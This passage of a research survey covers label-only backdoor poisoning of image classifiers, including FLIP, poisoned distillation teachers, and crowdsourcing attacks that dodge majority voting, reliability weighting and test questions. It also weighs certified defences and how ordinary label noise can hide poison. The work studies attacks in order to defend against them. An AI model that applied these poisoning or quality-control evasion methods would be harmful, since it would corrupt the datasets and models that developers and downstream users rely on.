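They also compared their method with the older object-combination attack, using a 5% budget for both, on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs that often show several kinds of object. The older attack succeeded 85% to 88% of the time, compared with 68% to 70% for their method. But average precision on the source class, a measure of how well the model detects those objects, was about 20 points lower with the older attack.

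Forty-five labels is fewer than the 75 images Turner and colleagues needed when they changed both the picture and the label. However, this attacker has to accept whatever trigger the search finds. To activate it, the attacker has to run each picture through a generator, which in these experiments also received the picture's true class.

### FLIP: a trigger that no photograph contains

Jha, Hayase and Oh assume that the attacker has already chosen a trigger and a target class. In their attack, FLIP (Flipping Labels to Inject Poison), the attacker first plants the backdoor in their own model in the usual way, then searches for labels that have a similar effect on training.

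In the main experiments, trucks are the source class and "deer" is the target class. The backdoored model is the "expert". The attacker can't give the victim this model, but saves its parameters at many points during training.

The attacker then searches for labels on the clean images that would push a model in the same direction. Starting from saved parameters θₖ, the attacker takes one training step on a batch with triggered trucks and arrives at θₖ₊₁. A second step, also from θₖ, uses the same batch with the triggers removed and adjustable labels, and leads to φₖ₊₁. The labels are "soft", which means that they divide the probability among the classes, for example 60% truck and 40% deer. The search adjusts them to minimise the matching loss

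‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²

This measure is 0 if both steps end in the same place and 1 if the second step doesn't move at all. If it were 0 throughout training, the new labels would reproduce the backdoored expert exactly, without any triggered pictures. In practice the match is imperfect, and the victim's model gradually drifts away from the expert.

Finally, the attacker has to turn the soft labels into ordinary ones. For each image, FLIP compares the score of the most likely wrong class with the score of the correct class. The attacker changes the labels of only the m images where the wrong class is furthest ahead.

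### How can labels teach an unseen pattern?

A linear model shows how this is possible. Suppose the model's score for "deer" is a weighted sum of pixel values. One training step then changes the weights in proportion to

Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)·xᵢ

where xᵢ is a picture, pᵢ is the model's current probability that it shows a deer, and yᵢ is 1 if its label is "deer" and 0 otherwise. The attacker can't change any xᵢ, but the labels determine how much of each picture goes into the sum, and whether the step adds or subtracts it.

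Changing labels can teach a model a pattern that no training picture contains. For example, a linear model might train on two pictures with two pixels each, (3, 2) and (2, 3). If the labels make training add the first picture to the weights and subtract the second in equal amounts, the weights move by a multiple of (1, −1). In a deep network, features take the place of pixels and change during training, so the attacker needs a search such as FLIP's to find a useful combination.

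Jha and colleagues checked whether FLIP simply picks images that resemble the trigger. Relabelling the 1,000 trucks whose pixels most closely matched the trigger gave a success rate of 18%, barely better than choosing trucks at random. FLIP also relabels images other than trucks. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, a paper on auditing such labels, Dey and Islam (2026) counted 1,297 trucks among 1,500 images that FLIP had relabelled, and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer".

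Some triggers are harder to build up from ordinary photographs. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with a small image network, measured on triggered trucks:

| Changed labels | Faint wave over the whole image | Small patch in every corner | Three altered pixels | Clean accuracy with the wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.38% |
| 150 | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% | 92.26% |
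| 300 | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% | 92.09% |
| 500 | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% | 91.73% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% | 90.68% |
| 1,500 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% | 89.87% |

With 1,000 changed labels, 2% of the training set, the wave trigger almost always worked. Clean accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points, or 1.8 according to the paper's abstract. The three-pixel trigger failed with the same number of changed labels. It changes the image the least, and combinations of natural photographs may not easily isolate three particular pixels. Xu and colleagues suggest that FLIP failed on MNIST in their own tests for a similar reason, because plain grey digits offer little material for building a wave.

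### How many more labels does FLIP need?

Turner and colleagues poisoned 75 images, or 0.15% of CIFAR-10. FLIP changed 1,000 labels, about 13 times as many, but used a different trigger. When Jha and colleagues tested FLIP with Turner and colleagues' corner patches, it needed about 300 labels, four times the 75 images.

The evidence for that lower figure is weaker. When Dey and Islam repeated the experiment with 1,500 changed labels, the wave succeeded 99.7% of the time, as expected, but the patch succeeded only 32.4% of the time. They ran this only once, and their test may not have matched the original. Their patch changed nine pixels, enough for one corner, whereas Jha and colleagues put a nine-pixel patch in each of the four corners.

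FLIP also had an easier task, because it only had to make the model misclassify trucks. When Jha and colleagues used the wave on images from all the other classes, changing 1,000 labels gave 88.9% success and changing 1,500 gave 95.6%. Given this, an attacker who can't alter the images might need up to 20 times as many examples as one who can. Larger datasets may be harder still, since 1,500 changed labels gave only 57% success on Tiny-ImageNet.

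Changing only labels also lowers clean accuracy more than also adding a trigger to the images does. FLIP puts false labels on ordinary trucks, which have no trigger for the model to associate with those labels, so the labels also affect how it classifies ordinary trucks.

The attacker doesn't need much computing power. Training one expert and producing one set of labels takes less than an hour on a single graphics card, and labels designed with one expert worked nearly as well as those designed with fifty. Knowledge of the training pictures matters much more. Changing 1,000 labels gave 63% success when the attacker knew only 40% of the pictures, and the same number of changed labels gave 16% when the attacker knew 20%. An annotator who receives a small part of a large dataset may therefore be unable to use FLIP.

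Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the attacker also needs to know the victim's network. In Jha and colleagues' tests, the success rate depended on the victim's network, but designing the labels on that same network helped little. With 1,000 changed labels, the attack on a ResNet-18 succeeded 87% of the time when the labels were designed on a ResNet-32, and 81% when they were designed on a ResNet-18. On a VGG network, it succeeded about 48% of the time in either case.

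Xu and colleagues describe FLIP as highly sensitive to a mismatch. Averaged over six datasets, FLIP often lowered clean accuracy by more than eight percentage points before it reached 50% success. They measured attacks on all classes except the target and used several datasets that Jha and colleagues hadn't tried, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. But FLIP clearly achieved its 99.4% under favourable conditions.

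### Labels from a poisoned teacher

Labels can also come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's answers, often because the teacher is too large to run on a phone. The developer gives clean pictures to the teacher and uses the probabilities it outputs as soft labels. If the teacher comes from an attacker, the attacker controls every label but none of the pictures.

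An ordinary backdoored teacher rarely passes its backdoor to a student through distillation. Jha and colleagues trained a teacher that responded to the trigger 99.9% of the time, but its student did so only 0.2% of the time. The student's training pictures don't contain the trigger, so the teacher classifies them normally and its answers carry little trace of the backdoor. Developers had therefore regarded distillation as a defence.

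Jha and colleagues' softFLIP attack defeats this defence by using the soft labels from the search without rounding them. To make the labels less suspicious, the attacker mixes each one with the correct label, which gets a weight of α:

| Weight α of the correct label | Attack success rate | Student's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 92.97% |
| 0.6 | 95.6% | 93.25% |
| 0.8 | 86.1% | 93.67% |
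| 0.9 | 33.6% | 93.91% |

These figures are for the wave trigger on a ResNet-18, which reached 94.09% clean accuracy when trained with correct labels. At α = 0.8, the attack therefore lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The three-pixel trigger still worked poorly, with a success rate of at most 44.5% on the smaller ResNet-32.

When Jha and colleagues converted the α = 0.8 labels to ordinary ones by keeping only the top class, the attack still succeeded 57% of the time. Some of the top classes must therefore have been wrong, and a developer who checked them could have found the errors. No top class would be wrong if each label gave the correct class a probability of at least 80%, but the paper's appendix suggests that they mixed the scores before turning them into probabilities, in which case α is not a share of probability.

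The attacker in these experiments also supplied the labels directly, as a remote labelling service could. Someone who offers a teacher for download would first have to train it to give those labels, including on the cropped and flipped pictures that the student's developer may feed it.

### What a defender can guarantee

The success of these attacks raises the question of how many false labels a model can provably withstand. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one classifier on each and lets the classifiers vote. A poisoned example can affect only the classifier trained on the part that contains it.

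Suppose 700 of 1,000 classifiers vote "bird" and 200 vote for the runner-up. Each vote that an attacker switches narrows the lead of 500 by at most two, so 249 switched votes can't change the result. In general, the prediction is safe against

⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2⌋

poisoned examples, with a small correction for ties. This holds however cleverly the attacker chooses them.

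The guarantee is much stronger if the defender can trust the pictures. All the classifiers can then share features a network has learned from all the unlabelled pictures, and each needs only a few labels to finish training. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, each classifier gets 50 labelled examples. Individual classifiers average 76% accuracy with shared features, but only 23% without them, which is too low for the vote to give a useful guarantee.

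Levine and Feizi report the largest attack for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and provably safe. These are the best results for each dataset:

| Dataset | Changed labels | Clean accuracy | Arbitrary additions or removals | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 645 | 93.9% | 509 | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 392 | 89.0% | 9 | 70.2% |
| German traffic signs | 176 | 95.8% | 20 | 89.2% |

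Altering an example counts as a removal and an addition, so nine changes on CIFAR-10 cover only four altered images. The defender can therefore guarantee safety against nearly a hundred times as many changed labels as altered images. On MNIST, where a classifier can learn the digits from very few examples, it is about two and a half times as many.

These numbers are lower limits on what an attacker needs, so they don't show that altering an image is a hundred times as powerful as changing a label. Much of the CIFAR-10 gap reflects how badly networks learn from a small set of examples that share no features. The gap does show how much a defender gains by collecting the images in-house, even if strangers label them.

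Levine and Feizi's method assumes that a single false label is enough to switch a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many false labels each classifier can withstand. When the training data is split into ten parts, the older method can certify at most five changed labels. On CIFAR-10, the new method certified a median of 219 with ten parts and 173 with 1,000.

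That is still below Levine and Feizi's 392, even though Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a more lenient median, taken over correctly classified images only. The two groups also used different classifiers. The new calculation shows that a defender can get a strong guarantee without hundreds of classifiers, but it doesn't raise the record for the median image.

The calculation can also certify a single model without any vote. For a very wide network with two classes and strong enough regularisation, the prediction for a test image is the sign of

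Σ yᵢ·Qᵢ

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the label, and Qᵢ measures the similarity between training image i and the test image. Changing a label reverses the sign of one term, so the attacker's best plan is to start with the terms that contribute most to the prediction. If the sum is 9 and the largest contributions are 3 and 2, one changed label lowers the sum to 3 and a second lowers it to −1. The prediction therefore survives one false label but not two.

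Using a ten-class extension of this method, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could still certify some CIFAR-10 test images against 1,000 changed labels, the number FLIP used. Levine and Feizi's vote with 1,000 classifiers can't certify any image against more than 500. But the new certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the partition guarantees extend to backdoors as long as the trigger doesn't already fool a model trained on clean data. The guarantee depends on the votes on the picture with the trigger, and a trigger that misleads even some of the clean classifiers narrows the lead. The medians above come from ordinary test images, so the CIFAR-10 result doesn't guarantee protection against Xu and colleagues' attack, whose generator can alter the whole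 picture, even though 45 changed labels are far fewer than 392.

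## Who can change labels in practice?

FLIP and the other label-only attacks assume that the attacker's labels reach the training set. Jha and colleagues argue that a colluding group of crowdworkers could easily mislabel a dataset unnoticed because crowdsourced labels are noisy anyway. But in their experiments they edited the final labels directly. In practice, other workers may outvote a crowdworker's answer, or a reviewer may correct it, before anyone trains on it.

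### From photograph to training example

Suppose a carmaker wants a model that recognises traffic signs. Drivers upload photographs, and the carmaker hires a vendor to label them. The vendor writes instructions and shows each photograph to three workers. Software combines their answers, a reviewer checks some of the results, and the carmaker stores everything in a database. Different people can tamper with the data at each step:

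| Step | Who has access | Can they change the photograph? | Can they change the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Driver | Yes | No, unless the carmaker keeps the driver's own tag |
| Instructions | Vendor's project manager | No | Yes, for every photograph that a rule covers |
| Annotation | Crowdworker | No | One vote out of three |
| Aggregation | Whoever runs the software | No | Yes |
| Review | Reviewer | No, but they may be able to reject it | Yes, for the photographs they check |
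| Storage | Database administrators, and intruders with their passwords | Yes | Yes |

The driver can attempt only clean-label attacks, since the vendor's workers choose the photograph's label. The crowdworker is limited to label-only attacks. If the vendor also collects the photographs, one dishonest manager there could carry out the original BadNets attack.

Changing the instructions given to annotators is an easily overlooked way to change labels. If someone adds a rule that stop signs with stickers belong in the category "other", honest workers will mislabel the very photographs the attacker is targeting, and their labels will all agree. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes 85 Google Docs containing instructions and training data that Scale AI, a large annotation vendor, used in its work for major clients. Anyone with the link could open them,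 and some were editable. There is no report that an outsider changed a labelling rule.

Access to the database is the most useful to an attacker, because an administrator can change a label without the workers voting on the change. A buyer can make this tampering easier to spot by keeping a separate copy of each worker's answers. If three workers answered "stop" and the database has "speed limit", someone changed the label after the vote.

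### Outvoting dishonest workers

Buyers of crowdsourced labels commonly ask several people about the same image and keep the most common answer. Suppose that a share p of the workers collude, that the software assigns three workers to each image at random, and that honest workers never make mistakes. The colluders decide the label if they fill at least two of the three places, which happens with probability

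3p²(1 − p) + p³

If 10% of workers collude, this is 2.8%. An attack that needs false labels on 1,000 particular images would then get about 28 of them, compared with about 100 if only one worker labelled each image. More votes help most when there are few colluders:

| Share of workers who collude | Changes out of 1,000, one label per image | Three labels per image | Five labels per image |
|---|---|---|---|
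| 5% | 50 | 7 | 1 |
| 10% | 100 | 28 | 9 |
| 20% | 200 | 104 | 58 |
| 30% | 300 | 216 | 163 |

FLIP would almost certainly fail with 28 changed labels, since even 150 rarely produced a working backdoor. An attack that uses a natural trigger would do no better, because about 97% of the images with the trigger feature would keep their correct labels and the model would learn to ignore the feature.

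The colluders could instead design the attack around the images they happen to control. In a dataset of 50,000 images, they would hold a majority on about 1,400. That may be enough for FLIP when it can choose the most useful images from a much larger pool, but the colluders could not choose theirs. When Jha and colleagues let the attacker see only a fifth of the images, the attack usually failed, so it would probably do even worse with an arbitrary 1,400.

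Two of the assumptions favour the defender, though. Honest workers make mistakes, which can give a lone colluder the second vote. In a two-class task where honest workers are wrong 10% of the time, about 95 of the 1,000 images would get the attacker's label, although 28 of those would have been wrong without any attack.

Random assignment matters more. If workers can choose which images to label, an attacker needs only two accounts. Both can pick the same 1,000 images, and their 2,000 false answers would decide all 1,000 labels. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* that malicious workers often have this choice.

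An attacker also doesn't have to know any of the workers personally. *Man vs. Machine* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) studied sites where customers pay people to run malicious campaigns, and collected data on these workers from Weibo, a Chinese social network. The sites suggest that an attacker with money could recruit colluders, although the jobs studied did not involve annotation.

### Earning trust before cheating

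Majority voting gives careful and careless workers equal weight. The Dawid–Skene model, from 1979, instead weights each worker's votes by an estimate of their reliability, and it doesn't need any known correct answers to do this. It alternates between estimating the most probable label of each image from the workers' current reliabilities and estimating each worker's reliability from how often they agree with those labels.

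For a task with two equally common answers, suppose a worker is right with probability r whichever answer is true. That worker's vote multiplies the odds in favour of their answer by

r / (1 − r)

A vote from a worker who is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds of the chosen label by 2.3, and a vote from one who is right 95% of the time multiplies them by 19. If one 95% worker votes "smile" and two 70% workers vote "no smile", the odds are 19 / (2.3 × 2.3), or about 3.5 to 1, in favour of "smile", so a single trusted worker can outvote two ordinary ones.

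The model is good at stopping an attacker who contradicts the majority every time, because it soon estimates their reliability at below 50% and then counts their vote against the answer they give. But an attacker can exploit the weights by answering honestly on most images and mislabeling a few.

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, worked out how to do this. They added simulated malicious workers to three sets of real crowdsourced answers and searched for the malicious answers that maximised

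(number of changed labels) + λ · Σ (αₖ + βₖ)

Here αₖ and βₖ are malicious worker k's estimated reliability on each of the two classes, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about looking reliable. Malicious workers designed this way agreed with everyone else on images where they could not change the outcome, and used the trust this earned them on images where the honest workers were divided.

In one dataset, workers judged whether people in 2,134 photographs were smiling from enjoyment, with about eight honest answers per photograph. When 27% of the workers were malicious, nearly half of the labels changed. Even two malicious workers who gave 250 answers each changed more than 10% of the labels, affecting over 200 photographs. Workers who gave random answers or always contradicted the majority had very little effect. In a third dataset, with 20 honest answers for each of 1,000 tweets, the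 disguised attack never changed more than about 2% of the labels.

The smile result suggests that the 2.8% from simple voting understates the risk, but the attackers in that test knew every honest worker's answers, and any wrong label counted as a success. Someone planting a backdoor needs to change the labels of particular images, and the honest workers may agree on most of those.

Disguise is now common in this research. *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses it in a system where people contribute measurements. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* gives simulated attackers a separate "disguise" setting.

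The attackers in *Attack under Disguise* also knew which method the platform used to combine answers. Chen, Yang and colleagues dropped that assumption, though in most of their tests the attackers could still see the honest answers. They designed attacks against one aggregation method and tried them on eight. In one dataset, workers judged whether the two descriptions in each of 8,315 pairs were of the same product. Attacks designed against Dawid–Skene or a simpler related method changed an average of 55% of the correct labels. The attackers used five accounts, fewer than 3% of all workers, but each account labelled half of the dataset, so together they supplied about 45% of the answers. A limit on how many items one account can label would have made this attack much harder.

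The attack also depended heavily on seeing other workers' answers. When the attackers saw the honest answers for only 30% of the items and labelled only that many, they changed between 0.16% and 1.84% of the correct labels across four datasets. A platform that keeps workers' answers private therefore removes much of the danger.

In some tasks, workers give a number instead of a category, and a lone attacker can shift the result without a majority. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, used 700 texts that workers had rated for emotion on a scale from −100 to 100. With 10% malicious workers, each targeted text had about ten honest ratings and one malicious one. The attackers kept their ratings within the range of the honest ones to avoid standing out. The average squared error rose to 93.69, so the typical shift was only about ten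 points. Splitting the raters into groups and taking the median of the groups' averages reduced the damage, as did removing the raters with the most influence on the result.

### Test questions

Platforms also mix in questions whose answers they already know, often called gold questions. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings of Figure Eight, a crowdsourcing platform. A new worker took a quiz of ten gold questions, and each later page had one gold question among its ten. Workers had to get at least 70% of the gold questions right.

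Colluding workers can identify test questions with a browser plug-in that pools the questions they have seen. Each ordinary question goes to only a few workers, while test questions are reused often, so the plug-in can detect them by their repetition. Checco and colleagues simulated this using records of real annotation jobs. In some settings, workers could skip eight of the ten questions on a page and still score above 70%. This assumed that every worker used the plug-in. If only 10% did, the time saved would be negligible.

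Someone planting a backdoor hardly needs the plug-in, because a backdoor requires few false labels and test questions are designed to catch workers who are careless all the time. Under Figure Eight's rules, a worker saw at most 19 test questions and would have to get six wrong to fall below 70% accuracy. A worker who falsifies 2% of their labels would, on average, deliberately get fewer than one of those questions wrong.

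Chen, Yang and colleagues also gave their simulated attackers ten test questions each:

| Task | Malicious workers' score | Honest workers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Putting events in order | 75.4% | 84.0% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 74.1% | 83.5% |
| Sentiment of company reviews | 86.9% | 79.5% |
| Matching products | 90.5% | 78.6% |

The attackers did better than honest workers on two tasks and worse on the other two. All four scores would have passed the 70% test.

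### Vendors and the people behind the accounts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all buy training data from Mercor, which recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Poorly paid labellers in Kenya, who are campaigning for better conditions, do other work (Koebler, 2026, *'AI Is African Intelligence'*). When a vendor hires an agency and the agency hires contractors, the AI company may not know who chose a given label. An account holder can pass the tests and then let someone else do the work. One person with three accounts could also supply all three answers for an image, even though the answers are meant to be independent.

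Vendors try to prevent label tampering with surveillance. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that freelancers on Scale AI's Outlier platform may face identity checks and screen monitoring. The privacy group noyb filed five complaints about these practices in October 2026, and Scale AI rejects the allegations. Identity checks make it harder to share accounts or open several. Monitoring is less useful against a verified worker who occasionally clicks the wrong label on purpose, because a deliberate error looks the same as a mistake in a screenshot.

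Recent reporting on the industry documents plenty of bad data, most of it from people who wanted to be paid for less work. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, describes a Scale AI programme for training Google's systems that was meant to employ experts. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and text written by GPT models. This shows that large amounts of false data can get past a major vendor's first checks, but none of it was aimed at a trigger, and an attack that relies on a few hundred consistent lies would look quite different.

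Intruders may also be able to change labels, because a password that lets them read a database sometimes lets them write to it as well. In 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used library that connects applications to AI services, and Mercor was among the companies affected. Nolan reports that an extortion group claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) notes that the breach also exposed contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers, so surveillance gives thieves more to steal. These reports concern stolen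 data, and none mentions altered labels.

A vendor's employees can do damage that checks on crowdworkers would never catch. Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) reports that Scale AI sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former Scale manager had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents while in contact with Mercor. This, too, is an allegation of theft, not tampering.

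There appears to be no public case of annotators planting a backdoor. That is only mildly reassuring, because backdoors are hard to notice and a company that found one might not announce it.

A buyer who doesn't trust the vendor can have its own staff relabel a random sample. If 1,000 of 50,000 labels are false, a sample of 500 will contain about ten of them. The staff would see those errors, though they might mistake them for ordinary carelessness. Xu and colleagues' generated trigger needed only 45 false labels on a dataset of this size, and a sample of 500 would miss all of them 64% of the time. The buyer would also have to pick the sample itself, after the final labels are in place, because otherwise a dishonest manager can work around the check.

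### When a model does the labelling

A developer can also use a language model instead of workers to label the data. If one model labels every image, an attacker who controls it could change all 1,000 labels in the earlier example instead of 28. Having the same model label each image three times adds little protection, because it will probably repeat the false label.

The attacker could tamper with the model, the developer's instructions to it, or the software that carries its answers back, such as LiteLLM. The malicious code in LiteLLM was designed to steal passwords and other credentials, but code in that position could in principle have rewritten labels too.

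A labelling model with an ordinary backdoor would label ordinary pictures normally, like the poisoned teacher that Jha and colleagues tested. An attacker who secretly gives the developer a labelling model therefore has to build one that gives the false labels the attack needs, or also get pictures with the trigger into the collection. For example, a driver could upload photographs of stop signs with yellow squares on them, and the backdoored model would label them "speed limit". This would be a dirty-label attack, even though the driver would not change any labels directly.

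An attacker who controls only the photographs might not need a backdoored labelling model to change their labels. Small changes to the pixels can make a model without a backdoor misread a photograph that any person would recognise as a stop sign. Human annotators would still label that photograph correctly, so this attack depends on the labelling being automatic.

This can happen even if the developer pays for human labels. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors hired to help train OpenAI's models were fired for having AI do the work. Agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors now audit them for such shortcuts, according to *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026). These contractors broke the rules, but nobody has accused them of poisoning data. Still, workers who consult the same chatbot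 no longer answer independently, so they affect a vote much as colluders would. If 30% of workers did this, the chatbot would decide the label on about 22% of images, even with three workers voting on each image.

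## Do ordinary label errors hide poisoned samples?

A reviewer who finds a stop sign labelled "speed limit" may have found an attack or a mistake. The more ordinary mistakes a dataset contains, the more likely the reviewer is to correct the label without investigating further. Researchers call these accidental errors label noise, and even the best-known datasets contain a lot of it.

### Error rates in test sets

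Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. Checking everything by hand would have cost too much, so they first used confident learning, an automatic filter that flags examples whose labels conflict with a model's predictions. They then showed flagged examples to five workers each on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site. The workers said whether each example belonged to its labeled class, the class the model predicted, both or neither. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers chose the labeled class. About half of the flagged examples had wrong labels by this standard.

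| Dataset | Contents | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
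| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |

The average error rate is 3.3%. These rates are lower limits because the workers saw only what the filter had flagged. Experts who checked 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures found a problem with 16% of the labels, which raises the estimate for ImageNet from 6% to about 20%. However, more than half of these problem labels named one of two classes shown in the picture.

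Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the same 50,000 ImageNet pictures from scratch and accepted a label if it named any of the objects they had marked. About 12% of the labels were wrong by that standard, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any ImageNet class. Estimates of ImageNet's error rate range from 6% to 20%, depending on how carefully people check and what they count as an error.

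### Error rates in training sets

Poison goes into the training set, where the error rate may be quite different from the validation set's. ImageNet's makers collected the pictures for its validation set, which researchers use for testing, up to three years after the training pictures. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that most training pictures labelled "canoe" show canoes, while all of those in the validation set show kayaks.

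*Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* (2019) reports seven clear errors among the most suspicious 0.3% of CIFAR-100's training images, or about 150 pictures. This doesn't show that the training labels are cleaner than the test labels, despite the test set's 5.85% error rate, because Northcutt and colleagues checked a much larger share of the test images (22%) and also counted pictures on which the workers couldn't agree.

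Some training sets clearly have a higher rate of label errors than the average test set. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages in a standard collection for document classification, most of which are training data. They found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, with rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) give a rate of 18.4% for Food-101N, a set of food photographs with labels from the web.

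The kind of error matters as well as the rate. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated datasets in which people draw a box around each object and name it. In Pascal VOC, only 0.2% of the objects had the wrong name, but the number of objects the original annotators had missed was 11.6% of the number they had marked. Deleting "car" from a picture's list of objects, as in the attack on multi-label models, may therefore be much easier to mistake for an ordinary error than changing "car" to "bus".

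### How much cover does an attacker get?

Suppose 1,500 labels in a set of 50,000 examples, or 3%, are wrong by accident. An attacker then adds a trigger to 25 pictures and relabels them. Zeng and colleagues reached 88% success with that number of poisoned pictures, using BadNets on CIFAR-10. The poisoned pictures now account for 25 of the 1,525 wrong labels, or one in 61.

If the buyer checks 500 random examples, the chance that the sample contains any poison at all is about

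1 − (1 − 500/50,000)²⁵ ≈ 22%

The sample would also contain about 15 ordinary mistakes. The buyer would need to check about 5,600 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned picture. A check of that size would find around 170 ordinary mistakes and, on average, three poisoned pictures.

A label-only attack such as FLIP needs many more false labels. If the attacker changes 1,500 labels, the error rate doubles to 6%, and a sample of 500 contains about 30 errors instead of 15. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. How suspicious it looks depends on the natural error rate:

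| Natural error rate | Share of wrong labels that are poison, with 25 poisoned pictures | Errors in a sample of 500, no attack | Errors in a sample of 500, 1,500 changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 in 11 | 2 or 3 | 17 or 18 |
| 3% | 1 in 61 | 15 | 30 |
| 10% | 1 in 201 | 50 | 65 |

In the cleanest dataset, the label changes multiply the error rate by seven. In the noisiest, they raise it from 10% to 13%, which wouldn't worry a buyer who isn't sure whether the normal rate is 6% or 20%. Ordinary label errors can therefore easily hide an attack that needs a few dozen false labels, but they can hide one that needs 1,500 only if the dataset is already poorly labeled.

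### How poison differs from a mistake

A count of label errors misses any pattern in them, and most backdoor attacks push labels towards a single class. By Dey and Islam's count of the labels FLIP changed, nearly a fifth of the pictures labelled "deer" would show something else, and anyone who looked at 20 pictures with that label would see about three trucks. Twenty-five poisoned pictures are much harder to find this way because they make up only 0.5% of the target class.

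Natural errors can concentrate in one class too. Kisel and colleagues estimate that nearly a quarter of ImageNet's training pictures labelled "tiger cat" show tigers. An attacker can also spread false labels across classes. In the BadNets variant that Nguyen and Tran (2021) call "all-to-all" in *WaNet*, the attacker relabels pictures from each class as the next class on the list.

The type of confusion is another clue, because people tend to mix up things that look alike. In a version of CIFAR-100 with crowdsourced labels, Li and colleagues found that 35% of the wrong labels named a class from the same group of related classes as the true one. Each group has five classes, so wrong labels picked at random would fall in the same group only 4% of the time. Few people would mistake a truck for a deer, but a dog labelled "cat" could be an honest error. Dey and Islam also ran FLIP on that pair,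 and 1,499 of the 1,500 new labels were "cat". An attacker who wants cars to ignore stop signs has less choice about which classes to confuse.

A wrong label is most suspicious when the picture also contains an odd pattern that appears in other mislabelled pictures. Three pictures of trucks that are labelled "bird" and contain the same yellow square, for example, are hard to explain as an accident. A repeated pattern alone is weak evidence of poisoning, because ordinary datasets contain them too. In ImageNet's validation set, 34 of the 50 "planetarium" pictures show the same building in Buenos Aires. Larson and Leach found identification codes from tobacco lawsuits on 92% of the pages in RVL-CDIP, and a classifier that used only these codes was right 69% of the time.

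Attacks differ in which of these clues they leave:

| Attack | Wrong labels that favour one class | Confusions people rarely make | Repeated pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets with false labels | Yes, except in the all-to-all version | Often | Yes |
| FLIP | Yes, in the tests so far | Depends on the two classes | No |
| Xu and colleagues' generated trigger | Yes | Often | A natural feature, such as a background |
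| Narcissus and the checkerboard | No wrong labels | No | Yes, but faint |
| Sleeper Agent | No wrong labels | No | None that people can easily see |

### Would a person notice?

Papers on clean-label attacks often justify them by saying that people would catch false labels. Turner and colleagues write that obviously wrong labels would raise suspicion if anyone inspected them, and *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* makes the same point more cautiously. This argument depends on someone actually inspecting the labels.

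In a test, Turner and colleagues hid 100 mislabelled pictures with a trigger among 50,000. They then trained a classifier on 1,024 clean pictures and used it to rank the whole set by loss. The 300 pictures with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas a random 300 would on average include fewer than one. People could easily see that the labels were wrong, but only after the ranking had narrowed the search.

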